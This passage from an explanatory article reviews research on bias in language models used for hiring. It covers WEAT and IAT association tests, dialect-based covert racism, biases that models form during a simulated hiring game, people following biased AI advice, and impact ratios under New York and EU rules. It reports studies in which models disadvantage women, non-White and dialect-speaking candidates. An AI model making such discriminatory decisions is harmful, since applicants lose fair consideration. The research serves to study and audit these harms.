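Kitahara and Yamaguchi, of the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, varied the job advertisement as well as the candidate. They tested six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Words like "competitive" and "decisive" in the advertisement, together with matching job titles, lowered the scores of female candidates. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who were not White. The profiles explicitly stated each candidate's gender or race, and they found in a follow-up experiment that this label was the main cause of the bias. This may partly explain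 why the results differ from those of Gao and colleagues, who used names.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi also ran the WEAT and present its effect sizes, between 1.01 and 1.45, as support for their results. But they ran it on two separate embedding models, not on the six models that rated the candidates. The scores confirm the already well-known gender stereotype in embeddings and can't show whether the models with the strongest associations discriminated most.

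The choice of names, labels, job advertisements and answer format can therefore change which group appears disadvantaged. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the effects of these design choices can be as large as the demographic bias the audit is meant to measure. A realistic audit is still more relevant than a word list, but developers should copy the actual job advertisements, CVs and instructions as closely as possible.

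### Dialect instead of names

A model can also infer a person's background from the way they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues had language models make hypothetical decisions about people based on short texts that did not mention race. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the study as evidence that models may recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalised dialects. In imagined criminal trials, the models were also more likely to convict speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death.

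Bui and colleagues found a similar pattern for jobs and German dialects. An association test that uses names or words for groups would miss a bias that appears only when a model is given text in the dialect.

### Biases that a model develops on the job

Association tests look for links that a model learned in training. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can also form new ones. They used a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people, set in an imaginary city with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the model hires one of four applicants, each from a different group, and then learns whether that person succeeded. It earns a point for each success.

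Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at every job, but the model isn't told this. If it hires a Tufa as a doctor and the Tufa does well, it may keep hiring Tufas as doctors and never get evidence that the other groups would have done just as well.

The 20 jobs fall into four classes, with doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors as typical examples. To measure how far a model sorts the groups into different classes, the researchers calculated a stratification index:

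SI = mean of [2 − H(p)]

Here p is the distribution of a group's jobs over the four classes, and H is its entropy in bits, a measure of how evenly the jobs are spread. The index is 0 if the jobs are spread evenly (H = 2), 1 if they are split equally between two classes, and 2 if they are all in one class. Random hiring gives an index of about 0.25, because each group gets only about ten jobs per game, so some unevenness arises by chance.

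| Who did the hiring | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than older and smaller ones, even though newer models usually do better on standard bias benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models draw firmer conclusions from early results.

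To check whether the models had associated the invented names with certain jobs from the start, the researchers measured how much each group's jobs differed from one game to the next. The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people, so most of the biases arose during the game. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.30 when it answered directly, so part of its sorting may reflect a fixed preference for certain names or for a place in the list of applicants.

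Most of these biases formed during the game, so an association test beforehand could not have found them. Raising the sampling temperature hardly helped, and asking the models to be fair worked only sometimes. A bonus for hiring different groups into each class of job worked much better, and brought bias in nearly all the models below the level expected from random choice.

The effect is probably weaker in ordinary CV screening. A real application contains far more than the name of a group. In a related task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. Many screening tools also never receive data on how the people they selected performed. The risk is greater for agents that use records of their past decisions to make new ones.

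### People who follow the model's advice

Employers often have a person review a model's recommendations, which could correct a bias that the tests missed. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 participants, who chose three of five candidates to interview across 1,526 scenarios. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from another group. The researchers invented the AI's advice so they could control its bias.

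Without advice, participants chose more White than other candidates for high-status jobs 49.3 per cent of the time. With advice that moderately favoured White candidates, the figure rose to 75.0 per cent, and with advice that always favoured them, to 90.4 per cent. When the advice always favoured the other group, the figure fell to 9.3 per cent. Participants who rated the advice as poor still followed it to a considerable extent.

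The participants also took an IAT on race and status. On average they associated White people with high status, but their individual scores did not help predict their choices. The analysis was exploratory, and a single IAT score is unreliable, so a weak link could still exist. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the IAT before the hiring task made people up to 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. None of the direct comparisons between taking the IAT before and after the task was significant, so this is weak evidence for using the IAT as training.

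### Impact ratios and legal duties

An employer with a limited number of interviews cares about which applicants score highest, and average scores may not show this. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants both average 60 points, with standard deviations of 15 and 10, and the employer interviews everyone above 75. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 159 people from the first group and 67 from the second get an interview.

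*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) compared common bias measures with the results of such selections for ten models and two tasks. Measures based on average gaps or on the distance between the groups' distributions did not reliably reflect the differences in who was selected. Even a measure taken from the model's predictions in the right task can therefore fail if it ignores how the employer uses those predictions.

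New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, looks at the selections themselves. Employers who use an automated tool for hiring or promotion need an independent bias audit, which reports an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the example, the ratio is 6.7/15.9, or 0.42. For tools that only give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. The law requires employers to publish the results but sets no pass mark. Federal regulators apply the four-fifths rule, so an employer with a ratio below 0.8 may have to show that the selection method is relevant to the job.

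The same gap in percentage points between two selection rates can produce very different ratios. A gap of three points, about the size that Gao and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, gives a ratio of 0.97 if the rates are 90 and 87 per cent, but 0.70 if they are 10 and 7 per cent. A small gap therefore matters most when the employer rejects nearly everyone.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable steps to prevent them. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest. In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)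 advises organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

Association scores have at most a supporting role under these rules. A WEAT can't replace the impact ratios in a New York audit. Neither Article 10 nor NIST's framework prescribes a particular measure of bias, so a provider could include an association test in its records of how it examined the data, but a low score isn't proof of fairness under either one. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) point out in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* that legal requirements to audit are still uncommon.

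### Deployed systems

The hiring experiments described here simulated the decisions. None of them filtered the data or models of a working system by an association score and then measured whether discrimination fell. Outside researchers can rarely run such a test, because most commercial screening tools are closed to them. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) mention one audit that a vendor cooperated with. It found no adverse impact, but its assumptions make the result hard to apply to other tools.

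Courts may obtain data that researchers can't. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling does not decide whether the claims are true. If the case reaches trial, the evidence will probably include how often the software rejected real applicants from each group.
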